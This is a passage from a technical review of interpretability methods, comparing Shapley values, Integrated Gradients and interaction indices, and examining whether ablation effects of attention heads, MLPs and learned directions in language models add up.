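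This difference matters in the earlier example of a prompt with 100 supporting sentences, where the output is the number of sentences present, capped at 70. Each single-feature effect is 0, and an additive model fitted to random halves of the prompt gives each sentence a coefficient of about 1. Each sentence's Shapley value is 70/100 = 0.7. With 50 sentences present, the Shapley values predict an output of 35, but the output is 50. Over random halves, their R² is about −8, much worse than always guessing the average. The strongly negative scores that Kang and colleagues found for Shapley values may have a similar cause.

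### Integrated gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids choosing an order by moving all features from the baseline to their actual values at the same time. Feature i gets

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα, for α from 0 to 1.

For network A at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the path consists of the points (α, α). The ReLU is inactive until α reaches 0.5, so the slope in each input is 0 on the first half of the path and 1 on the second, and the integral is 0.5 for each feature. In network B the slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so each feature again gets 0.5. The scores always sum to f(x) − f(b). This property is called completeness and is the same requirement as efficiency.

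*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) describes Integrated Gradients as a variant of the Shapley value for continuous players. The two methods can give different values because Integrated Gradients depends on the network's behaviour between the baseline and the actual input. Take f = x1x2² at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). Replacing either feature with its baseline value gives an output of 0, so both Shapley values are ½. On the straight path from the baseline to the input, both features equal α, so Integrated Gradients gives x1 the integral of α² from 0 to 1, which is ⅓, and x2 the integral of 2α², which is ⅔. Integrated Gradients also needs gradients, and points along the path may be off-distribution, such as a photograph at half brightness.

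Janizek and colleagues show that a single score per feature can reveal little about how a network uses its inputs. Their example is a network trained to compute exclusive or (XOR), where the output is high if exactly one of two inputs is on. With both inputs on, the output is about the same as at the all-zero baseline, so the joint effect is about 0. Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of 0, and so does the Shapley value, by efficiency and symmetry. Yet replacing either input alone with its baseline value would raise the output sharply. A feature that the network ignores also gets 0, so a score of 0 doesn't show whether the network uses a feature.

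### Separate scores for interactions

Several methods therefore give scores to pairs or larger sets as well. The oldest in common use, the Shapley interaction index, keeps the Shapley values for single features. Its score for a pair is the Shapley value of one feature when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. This rule is called the recursive axiom. For network A, the pair's score is 1 − 0 = 1, and for network B it is 0 − 1 = −1. (The indices in this section measure the effect of adding features, so for two features the pair's score is the interaction residual with its sign reversed.)

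The pair's score now distinguishes the two networks, but the scores no longer sum to the joint effect, so the index no longer satisfies efficiency. They sum to ½ + ½ + 1 = 2 in network A and ½ + ½ − 1 = 0 in network B, while the joint effect is 1 in both.

Dhamdhere and colleagues keep efficiency and give up the recursive axiom. Their Shapley–Taylor index scores sets of up to k features, where the user chooses k. With k = 2, each single feature gets its restore-one effect. For a pair, the index takes a random order of all features, switches on those that come before both members, and measures the pair's interaction in that setting. The pair's score is the average over all orders. In network A, each feature gets 0 and the pair gets +1. In network B, each feature gets 1 and the pair gets −1. The scores sum to 1 in both networks.

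Efficiency isn't enough to single out one index for interactions, so Dhamdhere and colleagues add an interaction distribution axiom. If a function's output is non-zero only when every feature in some set is on, the axiom requires that smaller sets get no credit unless they have the maximum size k. This keeps large interactions out of the scores for single features, but they must still be credited, so they are included in the scores for sets of size k.

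Tsai and colleagues object that this makes the scores less faithful to the network. In their example, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two, so one person alone produces 0. In larger groups, each person contributes 1 and each pair loses 0.2 through poor cooperation, so all 11 also produce 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. The Shapley–Taylor index therefore gives every person and every pair a score of 0, although a group of five would produce 3.

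The Faith-Shap index fits a model with terms for single features and pairs, using the same weights as the additive fit that gives the Shapley values. It satisfies efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity, but not the recursive axiom or the interaction distribution axiom. In the example, it gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the rule's values of 1 and −0.2.

For networks A and B, Faith-Shap gives the same scores as the Shapley–Taylor index, because a model with a pair term can match all four outputs exactly. The indices differ when there are more features than the maximum group size, k. The table shows both indices, with k = 2, for three-input networks that output 1 when the condition in the first column holds and 0 otherwise.

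| Output is 1 if | Shapley–Taylor: each feature, each pair | Faith-Shap: each feature, each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Any input is on | 1, −2/3 | 5/6, −1/2 |
| At least two are on | 0, 1/3 | 1/3, 0 |
| All three are on | 0, 1/3 | −1/6, 1/2 |

The Shapley–Taylor index gives the last two networks identical scores. No single input produces any output in either network, so the index must divide the joint effect of 1 equally among the three pairs. This is the same ambiguity as in networks A and B, but with pairs instead of single features.

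Faith-Shap distinguishes all three networks, but its scores can be hard to interpret. For the network that requires at least two inputs to be on, it assigns no interaction to any pair, although the remove-one and restore-one effects of every feature are zero. For the network that requires all three, it gives each feature a negative score, although switching a feature on never lowers the output. The scores are coefficients of a good overall fit, so a single score does not measure the effect of a particular change.

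Both indices take a lot of computation for long inputs. To save time in some experiments, Dhamdhere and colleagues first select the features with high Shapley values or Integrated Gradients scores, then compute interactions only among those. In the XOR network both features score 0, so this selection would discard the strongest interaction.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients twice. The score IG_i is itself a function of the input, so they use the same method to divide it among the features. For two different features this gives

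Γ_ij = (x_i − b_i)(x_j − b_j) ∫∫ αβ ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (b + αβ(x − b)) dα dβ,

with α and β both running from 0 to 1. What remains of IG_i after subtracting its interactions with all other features is the feature's own term, Γ_ii. All terms together sum to f(x) − f(b), and each pair appears twice, as Γ_ij and Γ_ji.

A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network with a smooth approximation, SoftPlus(z) = log(1 + exp(cz))/c, which approaches the ReLU as c grows. In the limit of large c, the pair terms Γ_12 and Γ_21 for network A are about 0.17 each, and each feature's own term is about 0.33. For network B, the pair terms are about −0.17 each and the own terms about 0.67. The pair terms have the same sign as the other indices, but in network A they add up to only about a third of the joint effect, even though neither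 input has any effect alone.

A plain product behaves similarly. For f = x1x2 with baselines of 0, the integral of αβ is ¼, so the two pair terms together get half of the product and the features' own terms get the other half. Integrated Hessians therefore does not satisfy the interaction distribution axiom, which requires the whole product to be assigned to the pair.

The main advantage of Integrated Hessians is speed. Janizek and colleagues timed the calculation of all pairwise interactions in a five-layer network for 1,000 inputs. With 500 features, they estimated that a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours, while they could run Integrated Hessians to completion. On simulated data with known interactions, Integrated Hessians ranked the interactions about as well as the two Shapley indices did.

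They also applied it to DistilBERT's judgements of film reviews. "Painfully" had a negative score of its own but a large positive interaction with "funny". In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the adjectives interacted positively with one another because, once one is present, another lowers the output by less than it would alone. These positive scores don't mean that "terrible" and "awful" together make a review sound better.

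### Scoring whole groups

Tsang and colleagues use this sentence to argue that an interaction score is the wrong way to describe a group's contribution. "Bad" and "awful" clearly make the review more negative together, so in their view the pair should get a negative score. Archipelago, their method, first finds groups of interacting features by the tests described earlier. It then gives a group G the score

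f(features in G at their actual values, all others at baseline) − f(baseline).

In both networks A and B, the two inputs form one group with a score of 1. Archipelago also assigns their interaction a strength of 1 in both networks, because it squares the residual and loses the sign. A user would learn that the two inputs interact and together raise the output by 1, but not whether both are needed.

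Archipelago satisfies an axiom called Set Attribution. If a network is a sum of functions of separate groups, and each function is zero at the baseline, each group must get the value of its own function. For x1x2 + x3 at (2, 3, 4) with baselines of 0, the group of x1 and x2 gets 6 and x3 gets 4. Integrated Hessians gives the pair terms only 3 of the 6. The Shapley–Taylor index also fails the axiom, because it can divide a group's value between the group and its members, as it does in network B. Archipelago, however, doesn't divide a group's value among its members. Janizek and colleagues point out that its score is equivalent to a Shapley value for the whole group and doesn't measure interaction. Both descriptions are correct, and which score is useful depends on whether the user wants to know what a group contributes or how its members combine.

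Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, also credit interacting features as a group. Their example is f = x1 + 2x2x3 at (1, 1, 1), with features that average zero. All three Shapley values are 1, although changing x2 or x3 has twice the effect of changing x1. Their method gives 1 to x1 and 2 to the group of x2 and x3. To find the groups, it tests a feature against a set of others at once and splits the set in half only if it finds an interaction, so the number of tests for d features grows roughly as d log d instead of d².

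Grouping works best when the features form a few small groups that don't interact with each other. If feature 1 interacts with 2 and 2 with 3, all three end up in one group, and the group can keep growing this way until it contains most of the input. Its score is then close to the joint effect and doesn't separate the effects of individual features. Sivill and Flach ignore interactions below a threshold, which prevents some of this growth, but then the group scores may not sum exactly to the joint effect.

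| Method | Network A: each feature | Network A: pair | Network B: each feature | Network B: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.5 | none | 0.5 | none |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | none | 0.5 | none |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap | 0 | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Hessians (both pair terms) | 0.33 | +0.35 | 0.67 | −0.35 |
| Archipelago | none | 1 | none | 1 |

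### Do Shapley values describe non-additive networks?

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that Shapley values are uninformative for models that aren't additive. Their main example is a product of d independent features, each with an average of zero. They remove features by averaging the output over the features' possible values, which gives zero if even one feature is missing. Each feature therefore gets an equal share of the output, f(x)/d, regardless of its own value. With x = (100, 0.1), the product is 10 and each feature gets 5, although the first value is a thousand times as large as the second.

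Kumar and colleagues trace this to the linearity axiom. A rule that gives dummy features nothing and divides the joint effect equally among the others satisfies efficiency, symmetry and dummy. For f = 3x1 + x2 at (1, 1) with baselines of 0, it gives each feature 2, which is useless to anyone who wants to know which input matters more. Linearity excludes this rule and requires 3 and 1. But for a product, the Shapley value also divides the effect equally, and they consider it just as useless there. They conclude that linearity suits additive models and has little justification for others. They also cite a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

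The product example seems to us less damaging than it looks. Replacing either 100 or 0.1 with 0 lowers the output from 10 to 0, so the two features are equally important for that replacement. Their sizes matter for small changes, which the Shapley value doesn't measure. Raising the first value by 1 adds 0.1 to the output, while raising the second by 1 adds 100. The equal shares also depend on the baseline. With baselines of 1, the Shapley values are 54.45 and −45.45.

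The objection is stronger for networks A and B, which have the same scores under the same replacements even though replacing one feature has opposite effects in the two networks. The objection also applies when a dataset contains two copies of a feature. In network B, each input gets ½. Suppose the second input has an exact copy, and the network outputs 1 if any of the three is on. Each then gets ⅓, so the first input's share falls although the outputs for real data are the same. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore produce different numbers, depending on whether the auditors count a stand-in for a protected characteristic as a separate feature.

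They also question whether dividing credit matches how people explain things. Suppose a beetle's wings grow long at a certain temperature if it has either of two mutations, and this beetle has both. People would explain the long wings by the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. In a network with these three inputs, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. The ranking is sensible, but the values don't show that the temperature was necessary. The single-feature effects do, because they are 1 for the temperature and 0 for each mutation.

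Other methods avoid part of the problem by scoring sets of features. Faith-Shap and the Shapley–Taylor index add scores for interactions, and Shapley Sets gives each group of interacting features a single score. A defender of the plain Shapley value can still argue that it divides a total fairly, as it was designed to, and that the error is using the shares to predict the effect of changing the input.

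### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues examine such predictions in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). They treat the use of scores as a hypothesis test, in which someone sees a network's scores and has to answer a yes-or-no question about its behaviour. They prove that if the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it easily is for neural networks, any complete and linear attribution method can fail to do better than random guessing. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley values in SHAP are both complete and linear.

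Networks A and B show how scores can be that uninformative. Suppose we ask whether replacing feature 1 alone would change the output. The answer is yes for A and no for B, but the scores are 0.5 and 0.5 in both. Someone who sees these scores and answers "yes" with probability p is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities sum to 1 for any p, as they would for someone who hadn't seen the scores.

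Even when a model has no interactions, a person who wants a higher score can't always tell from an input's Shapley value whether to raise that input. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a model computes f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)² from a single input x with mean 0 and variance 1. Its average output is 0, and its output for a person with x = 1 is 2, so the Shapley value of x is 2. The model f(x) = 2x has the same average output, and this person would get the same output and Shapley value from it. Raising x would increase the second model's output but lower the first's, which is already at its maximum.

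The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but the scores can still be informative for some networks and questions. For example, if a user already knows that the model is linear, dividing a feature's Shapley value by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the slope exactly. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that aren't complete, such as single-feature effects, which are linear but sum to 2 in network A and to 0 in network B. Each single-feature effect exactly answers the question about replacing that feature, but it doesn't help with the question about raising x.

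Bilodeau and colleagues prove that running the model many times can answer a specific question better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients can. For example, a researcher can find out how income affects a predicted loan default by running the model with different incomes. Bilodeau and colleagues also report that the two methods fail on neural networks with real data, as well as on specially constructed functions.

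### Testing whether an additive model is enough

Enouen and Liu prove that Shapley values can settle every hypothesis about a class of models if and only if no model in the class has feature interactions. They also prove that Faith-Shap with terms up to size k can settle every hypothesis if and only if no model in the class has interactions among more than k features. Both theorems concern conditional removal, not constant baselines. Both also treat the Shapley value as a function of the input, so they assume that its values at many inputs are known. The two one-input models in the previous example have no interactions, but the score at x = 1 alone is not enough to tell them apart.

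They derive a practical check from this, which is to train an additive model, a sum of one-feature functions, on the same data as the network. If the additive model matches the network's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, they consider Shapley values generally trustworthy for that dataset.

| Task | Network | Additive model | Model with some interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly demand for shared bikes (error, lower is better) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
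| Tree species on a plot of land (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| 200 bird species in photographs (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

For bikes, the time of day interacts with whether it is a working day. For trees, altitude and soil type carry some of the same information. In both tasks, a model with a few interactions does slightly better than the network. For birds, the additive model, which sums separate contributions from image patches, is far less accurate than the network, even when it allows interactions within blocks of 3 by 3 patches. Enouen and Liu take this as strong evidence that Shapley values oversimplify what the image network does.

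The bird result is consistent with that, but the gap could have other causes. They acknowledge that a better additive architecture might reduce it. Accuracy is also an indirect measure, because two equally accurate models can respond differently when a feature is replaced. Reproducing the network's predictions is a more relevant test than matching its accuracy.

Passing the check doesn't guarantee that the theorem's condition holds, either. Enouen and Liu prove that when features are correlated, some additive models still have interactions under conditional removal. In the earlier example of two inputs that are always equal, for instance, the network f(x1, x2) = x1 is additive and would pass the check perfectly, but conditional Shapley values give half of the credit to x2, which the network ignores. The check also compares models on complete inputs from the dataset, while an ablation study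 runs the network on mixtures of actual and baseline values. A network that looks additive on real data may not be additive on those mixtures.

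## Do effects sum when internal components are fixed instead of inputs?

Researchers also ablate parts of the network itself. In a transformer, each layer contains several attention heads and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. All of them read from the residual stream, the running sum carried by the residual connections, and add their outputs to it. To ablate a head, a researcher replaces its output with a fixed value and runs the rest of the network. The value can be zero, the head's average output or, in activation patching, its output on a second prompt.

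Replacing one input leaves the other inputs unchanged, but ablating a head changes the residual stream that every later component receives, so those components may change their outputs too. Ablating one of those later components as well removes its response to the first ablation. The effects of the two ablations may therefore not sum even when every step is affine, although affine steps would guarantee that the effects of replacing inputs do.

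Suppose component A comes before component B, A normally outputs 1, and ablation sets an output to 0.

| Arrangement | Nothing ablated | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: B copies A, and only B adds to the output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Backup: both add to the output, and B equals 1 − A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Erasure: both add to the output, and B equals −A/2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |

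In each row, the interaction residual equals the change in B's output when A goes to 0. That output falls from 1 to 0 in the chain, rises from 0 to 1 in the backup arrangement, and rises from −0.5 to 0 under erasure.

### Later layers that compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured such responses in a language model with 7 billion parameters by comparing two effects of ablating each layer. The direct effect is the change in output when all later components keep their original outputs. The total effect is the change when later components can respond, as in an ordinary single ablation. In the backup row of the table, A has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0.

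They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named person plays, and recorded the logit of the model's most likely next token. They ablated an attention layer or an MLP by replacing its output at the last token with its outputs on 15 other prompts. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation should also disrupt later layers that rely on the missing output. But the total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers.

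In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the logit. McGrath and colleagues called this compensation the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs also compensated. They normally lower the logit of the most likely token, but they lowered it less once the attention layer supporting that token was ablated. For ablations of middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention did more of the compensating after ablations of early layers, while MLPs did almost all of it at layer 23 of 32.

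Earlier researchers suspected that dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, caused this self-repair. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself may sometimes break components and so favor robust networks, but they call this conjecture.

If later layers restore 70% of the loss, the total effect is only about 30% of the direct effect, so ablating a single layer is a poor guide to what it contributes in the intact network. Ablating one layer at a time also doesn't measure whether the effects of several layers add up.

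### The interaction inside a single patching effect

Even the effect of patching one component depends on the state of the others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues analyse this with four runs of the network. The first two are ordinary runs, one on a clean prompt and one on a corrupted prompt. The third repeats the clean run with the component's output taken from the corrupted run, and the fourth repeats the corrupted run with the component's output taken from the clean run.

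These are the four settings of a two-feature ablation, where one "feature" is the component and the other is everything that bypasses it. For an attention head, the bypass is the residual stream from earlier layers plus the other heads in the same layer. The effect of corrupting the component in the clean run, which researchers usually report, is then a remove-one effect. The effect of restoring it in the corrupted run is a restore-one effect, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues call it the pure indirect effect. They write

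patching effect = pure effect + interaction.

Their interaction term is the remove-one effect minus the restore-one effect, so it has the opposite sign to the interaction residual used here.

They tested this on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. A typical prompt is "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". The measured output is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Earlier work by Kevin Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads for this task. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John", and name mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output. The corrupted prompts contain three different names, so no name repeats.

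The effects for five of the heads, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs, were as follows. "L9H9" means head 9 in layer 9, counting from 0.

| Head | Role | Remove-one (patching) effect | Restore-one (pure) effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 0.29 | 2.58 | −2.28 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | −0.47 | 1.09 | −1.56 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repetition | 1.08 | 0.02 | +1.06 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 1.21 | −0.02 | +1.24 |
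| L10H7 | Pushes towards the wrong name | −1.25 | −1.61 | +0.37 |

Ranking heads by the usual patching effect would suggest that L9H6 harms the task, since corrupting it raises the output. L9H6 ranks 142nd of the 144 heads by that measure but second by the pure effect. The pure effect can also miss a head's contribution. L5H5 has almost no pure effect because restoring its output alone does little while the other heads are still processing a prompt without a repeated name.

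The word "pure" is therefore too strong, because the pure effect also depends on the state of the other heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend using the interaction as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate it.

How much the two measures disagree depends on the corrupted prompt. On a task where the prompts in a pair differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the rank correlation between the two effects across heads was 0.996. For indirect object identification, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three different names. With three different names in the larger GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15. Small changes to the prompt move the component and its bypass only slightly, so by the curvature bound, the interaction is small.

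### Why compiled networks show almost no interaction

Some researchers test interpretability methods on transformers whose weights come from a program instead of training. The compiler Tracr translates a short program into weights, so the correct explanation of the network is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between each component and its bypass in 129 such networks. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs.

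Vaidyanathan and colleagues trace this to the way Tracr lays out the residual stream. Different program variables occupy separate directions, at right angles to one another, and an operation takes its input only from the directions that hold its own variables. Patching a component therefore affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations also reads another variable that the corruption changed, as when it compares two counts. In the other 30 networks, the interaction was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. Trained networks don't separate variables this way, so a patching method that works well on compiled networks may fail on trained ones.

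This result concerns one component and its bypass, so it doesn't mean that the effects of two components in a compiled network add up. If one operation passes its result to the next, as in the chain in the first table, removing either can remove the same contribution to the output.

### Chains, overlap and harmful heads

A negative residual means that a component's effect falls once the other component is gone, and a positive one means that it rises.

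Vaidyanathan and colleagues found both signs in GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than task. The prompts have the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the output is the average logit of the valid endings (those above 32) minus the average logit of the others. They ablated the early MLPs by replacing each one's output with its average over prompts where the first year ends in 01. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the output by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. These effects sum to 0.891, but ablating both MLPs lowered the output by 1.107.

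| Pair of MLPs | Interaction residual |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.286 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.391 |
| 0 and 3 | −0.361 |
| 1 and 2 | +0.216 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.039 |
| 2 and 3 | +0.134 |

The negative residuals are consistent with later MLPs using what MLP 0 computes. Once MLP 0 is ablated, they have less to use, so ablating them matters less. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the positive residuals to overlap, because if MLP 2 does some of the same work as MLPs 1 and 3, each matters more when the other is missing. That is plausible, but erasure also gives a positive residual, as the first table shows. MLP 1 could be suppressing part of what MLP 2 contributes, and the four outputs aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. The signs were the same when each MLP's replacement came from the matching year-01 prompt instead of an average.

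Among the heads for indirect object identification, the sign of the residual depends more clearly on the roles of the two components. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that helps detect the repetition had negative residuals. For example, L8H6 and L5H5 have single effects of 1.21 and 1.08 and a residual of −0.50, so ablating both lowers the output by 1.79 instead of 2.30. These pairs form a chain, since the S-inhibition head depends on information from the earlier head.

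All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that pushes towards the wrong name had positive residuals. Ablating L10H7, one of these harmful heads, raises the output by 1.25 in the intact network but by only 0.62 if L8H6 is already ablated. Measured as a drop in output, its effect goes from −1.25 to −0.62, a residual of +0.63. L10H7 depends on L8H6, much as L8H6 depends on L5H5, but the sign is reversed because L10H7's contribution is harmful. A positive residual therefore doesn't prove that two components are backups for each other.

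The interaction between a head and its bypass is not enough to determine this either. L5H5 and L10H7 both have positive interaction terms, yet their residuals with L8H6 have opposite signs. The term measures a head's interaction with the rest of the network as a whole, and interactions with different heads can cancel.

### Ablating more heads with less effect

Negative residuals can make a larger ablation less damaging than a smaller one. In the same task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole groups of heads with those heads' outputs on the corrupted prompts.

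| Heads ablated | Fall in the output |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the two groups' effects added up, ablating all 144 heads would lower the output by 6.19. The residual between the groups is −2.52. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the output less than ablating the 26 did on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts don't explain the difference.

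The 118 other heads help the network when the circuit is intact, so ablating them lowers the output by 1.44. Once the circuit heads are ablated, however, the other heads push towards the wrong name, and ablating them too raises the output by about 1.1. Researchers often judge a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much the output falls. Here, using that result to predict the other heads' effect without the circuit would get the sign wrong.

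Heads within the circuit also interact. The 26 single-head effects sum to about 5.66, compared with a joint effect of 4.75. The gap of 0.91 understates how much the heads interact, because chains of heads make the joint effect smaller while backups and harmful heads make it larger, and these differences partly cancel.

### Main heads and their backups

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the backup heads in this task directly. Wang and colleagues had labelled three heads as the main name movers and eight others as backups. The new experiments ablated a head by setting its output to zero. The intact network's output, again the difference between the two names' logits, was 2.57.

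| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

They describe a random group of equal size as approximately additive but give no figure. The main heads interact little with each other, as do the backups. Most of the interaction is between the two groups, where the residual is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Someone who tested only the three main heads would therefore find almost perfect additivity and conclude that name movers hardly matter.

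With the main heads ablated, the average effect of ablating one backup rose from 0.046 to 0.102. The eight separate effects then sum to about 0.82, but ablating all eight backups together lowered the output by 1.02. So a little of the interaction comes from backups compensating for one another, even after the main heads are ablated.

Gong and colleagues also recorded how much each group of heads contributed directly to the output.

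| Group | Intact network | Main heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main heads | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The eight backup heads gained 1.11 and contribute to the repair: ablating the main heads while holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the output by a further 0.57. But the other heads gained 1.16, so the backups account for only about half of the compensation among heads. This resembles the Hydra result, where some of the compensation came from weaker opposition to the answer.

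The backups' effects grew gradually as the researchers scaled down the main heads' outputs by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The backups kept about 80% of this growth when the researchers held the original normalisation divisors fixed throughout the network, so normalisation was not the only cause.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues got more mixed results for the same eight heads. They replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from corrupted prompts instead of zeros, and tested the backups one at a time. Three of the four backups that behave most like name movers had residuals of at most 0.02 with the group of main heads. The largest residual, 0.60, was for L11H2, which hurts performance on the task in the intact network but helps once the main heads are ablated. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable because the replacement values differ, and a poor choice of constant can account for most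 of a component's measured effect.

### Finding a dormant backup

Ablating heads one at a time can't find a backup that does nothing in the intact network. In the backup row of the first table, B has an effect of 0, the same as a component that the network never uses. Gradients don't help either if the backup has no influence while the main component is present.

Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the main heads, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. They measure each effect by the changes in all the next-token logits, giving more weight to tokens to which the intact network assigns high probability.

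This comparison captures interactions of every size. The change in a candidate's effect, before the researchers take its magnitude, equals the sum of all interaction residuals that contain the candidate and at least one removed head. With three main heads, there are seven such residuals: three pairs, three triples and one set of four. Measuring them separately would take many more runs, but residuals with opposite signs can cancel in the sum.

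The method ranked a randomly chosen documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact network using single ablations or gradients. However, its top eight heads included only four of the eight documented backups. A simpler score, based on whether a head tends to be active on the same prompts as the main heads, reached 93%, but ablating its top eight heads came less close to reproducing the effect of ablating the documented backups.

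Eight other language models have no documented backups to compare with. Gong and colleagues instead ablated each model's four main induction heads, which help it continue repeated sequences, together with ten more heads. In every model, the ten chosen by their method did more damage than ten random ones. Heads chosen by ordinary single ablation did even more damage in three of the eight models, so the extra measurement doesn't always improve the choice.

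### Learned directions in one layer

Heads may not be the best units to ablate, since one head can have several functions. An alternative is to ablate the directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a vector from the residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable concept. The directions add up to the vector, apart from a small error, but their effects on the output may not add up.

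Ma and colleagues tested this on all 18 combinations of three language models and six tasks. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active directions at one layer and one token. They kept or removed each direction with equal probability, left the rest of the vector unchanged and ran the remaining layers. They did this for 384 random subsets per prompt, fitted an additive model to 256 of them and tested it on the other 128.

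For the typical prompt, the additive model left only 1.5% to 8.2% of the variance unexplained, depending on the combination. These effects are much closer to additive than those of the groups of heads above. One likely reason is that all 16 directions are in the same layer and at the same token, so removing one can't change another. They act like separate inputs to the remaining layers, and the chains and backups in the first table can't form among them. Removing them also has a limited effect, because the rest of the vector stays the same. When the experimenters removed only half of each contribution, the unexplained share fell in eight of the nine combinations they tried.

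To test whether the result depends partly on the learned directions, they compared these directions with rotated ones. The rotation replaces the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures of them that have the same sum and span the same space. The random subsets then produce vectors with the same average and spread, so any difference can't come from larger changes to the activity. The learned directions left less variance unexplained in all 18 combinations. In Mistral-7B, the unexplained variance for subject–verb agreement was 2.2% with the learned directions and 12.0% with the rotated ones, while for the greater-than task the two values were almost equal, at 6.5% and 6.6%.

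Adding a term for every pair of directions increased the number of coefficients from 17 to 137. It raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs from 0.978 to 0.996, and it helped in all 18 combinations. The additive model already ranked subsets well, so the gain matters most for finding the single best one. The subset with the highest predicted output fell short of the best tested subset by 2.7% of the range of outputs under the additive model, and by 0.5% with the pair terms.

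The effects usually became more additive in later layers. In Mistral-7B, on a name-copying task, the unexplained share fell from 17.7% at layer 8 to 2.0% at layer 24. It fell in eight of nine such comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B on the same task, where it rose from 20.0% to 25.6%. A direction in a late layer passes through fewer non-affine operations before the output, which would explain the trend. The rotated directions also became more additive in eight of the nine comparisons, so at least part of the improvement comes from the shorter remaining computation rather than from better directions.

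### Adding directions instead of removing them

Researchers also use learned directions for steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each for a different layer, and tried 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations. For each one, they measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They used half of these combinations to fit the models that predict accuracy and the other half to test them.

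| Experiment | Rank correlation, additive | Rank correlation, with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing directions (average of 18 combinations) | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| Steering | 0.587 | 0.779 |

In the steering experiment, the additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained, and adding pair terms only reduced this to 39%. Summing the separate effects of steering directions is therefore a poor way to choose a combination of them. The results also varied between subjects such as law and physics.

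Adding a vector doesn't overwrite anything, so in an affine network the effects of several additions would sum exactly, even across layers. A chain like the one in the first table therefore can't explain the interaction between the steering directions, although they are in different layers. The measure of output is a more likely cause. An answer changes only when a different option gets the highest logit, so two directions that are each too weak to change an answer may change it together. Steering can also move the activity further from its normal range than removing directions does. The experiments differ in all these ways, but repeating the steering test using logits instead of accuracy would show how much of the interaction comes from counting correct answers.

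## How should a study test whether its single-feature effects sum?

One extra run of the network is enough for a first check. A study that measures d single-feature effects has already run the complete input and d altered copies of it, so it only needs to add a run with every feature at baseline. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the features, the output scale and the baselines before looking at any results.
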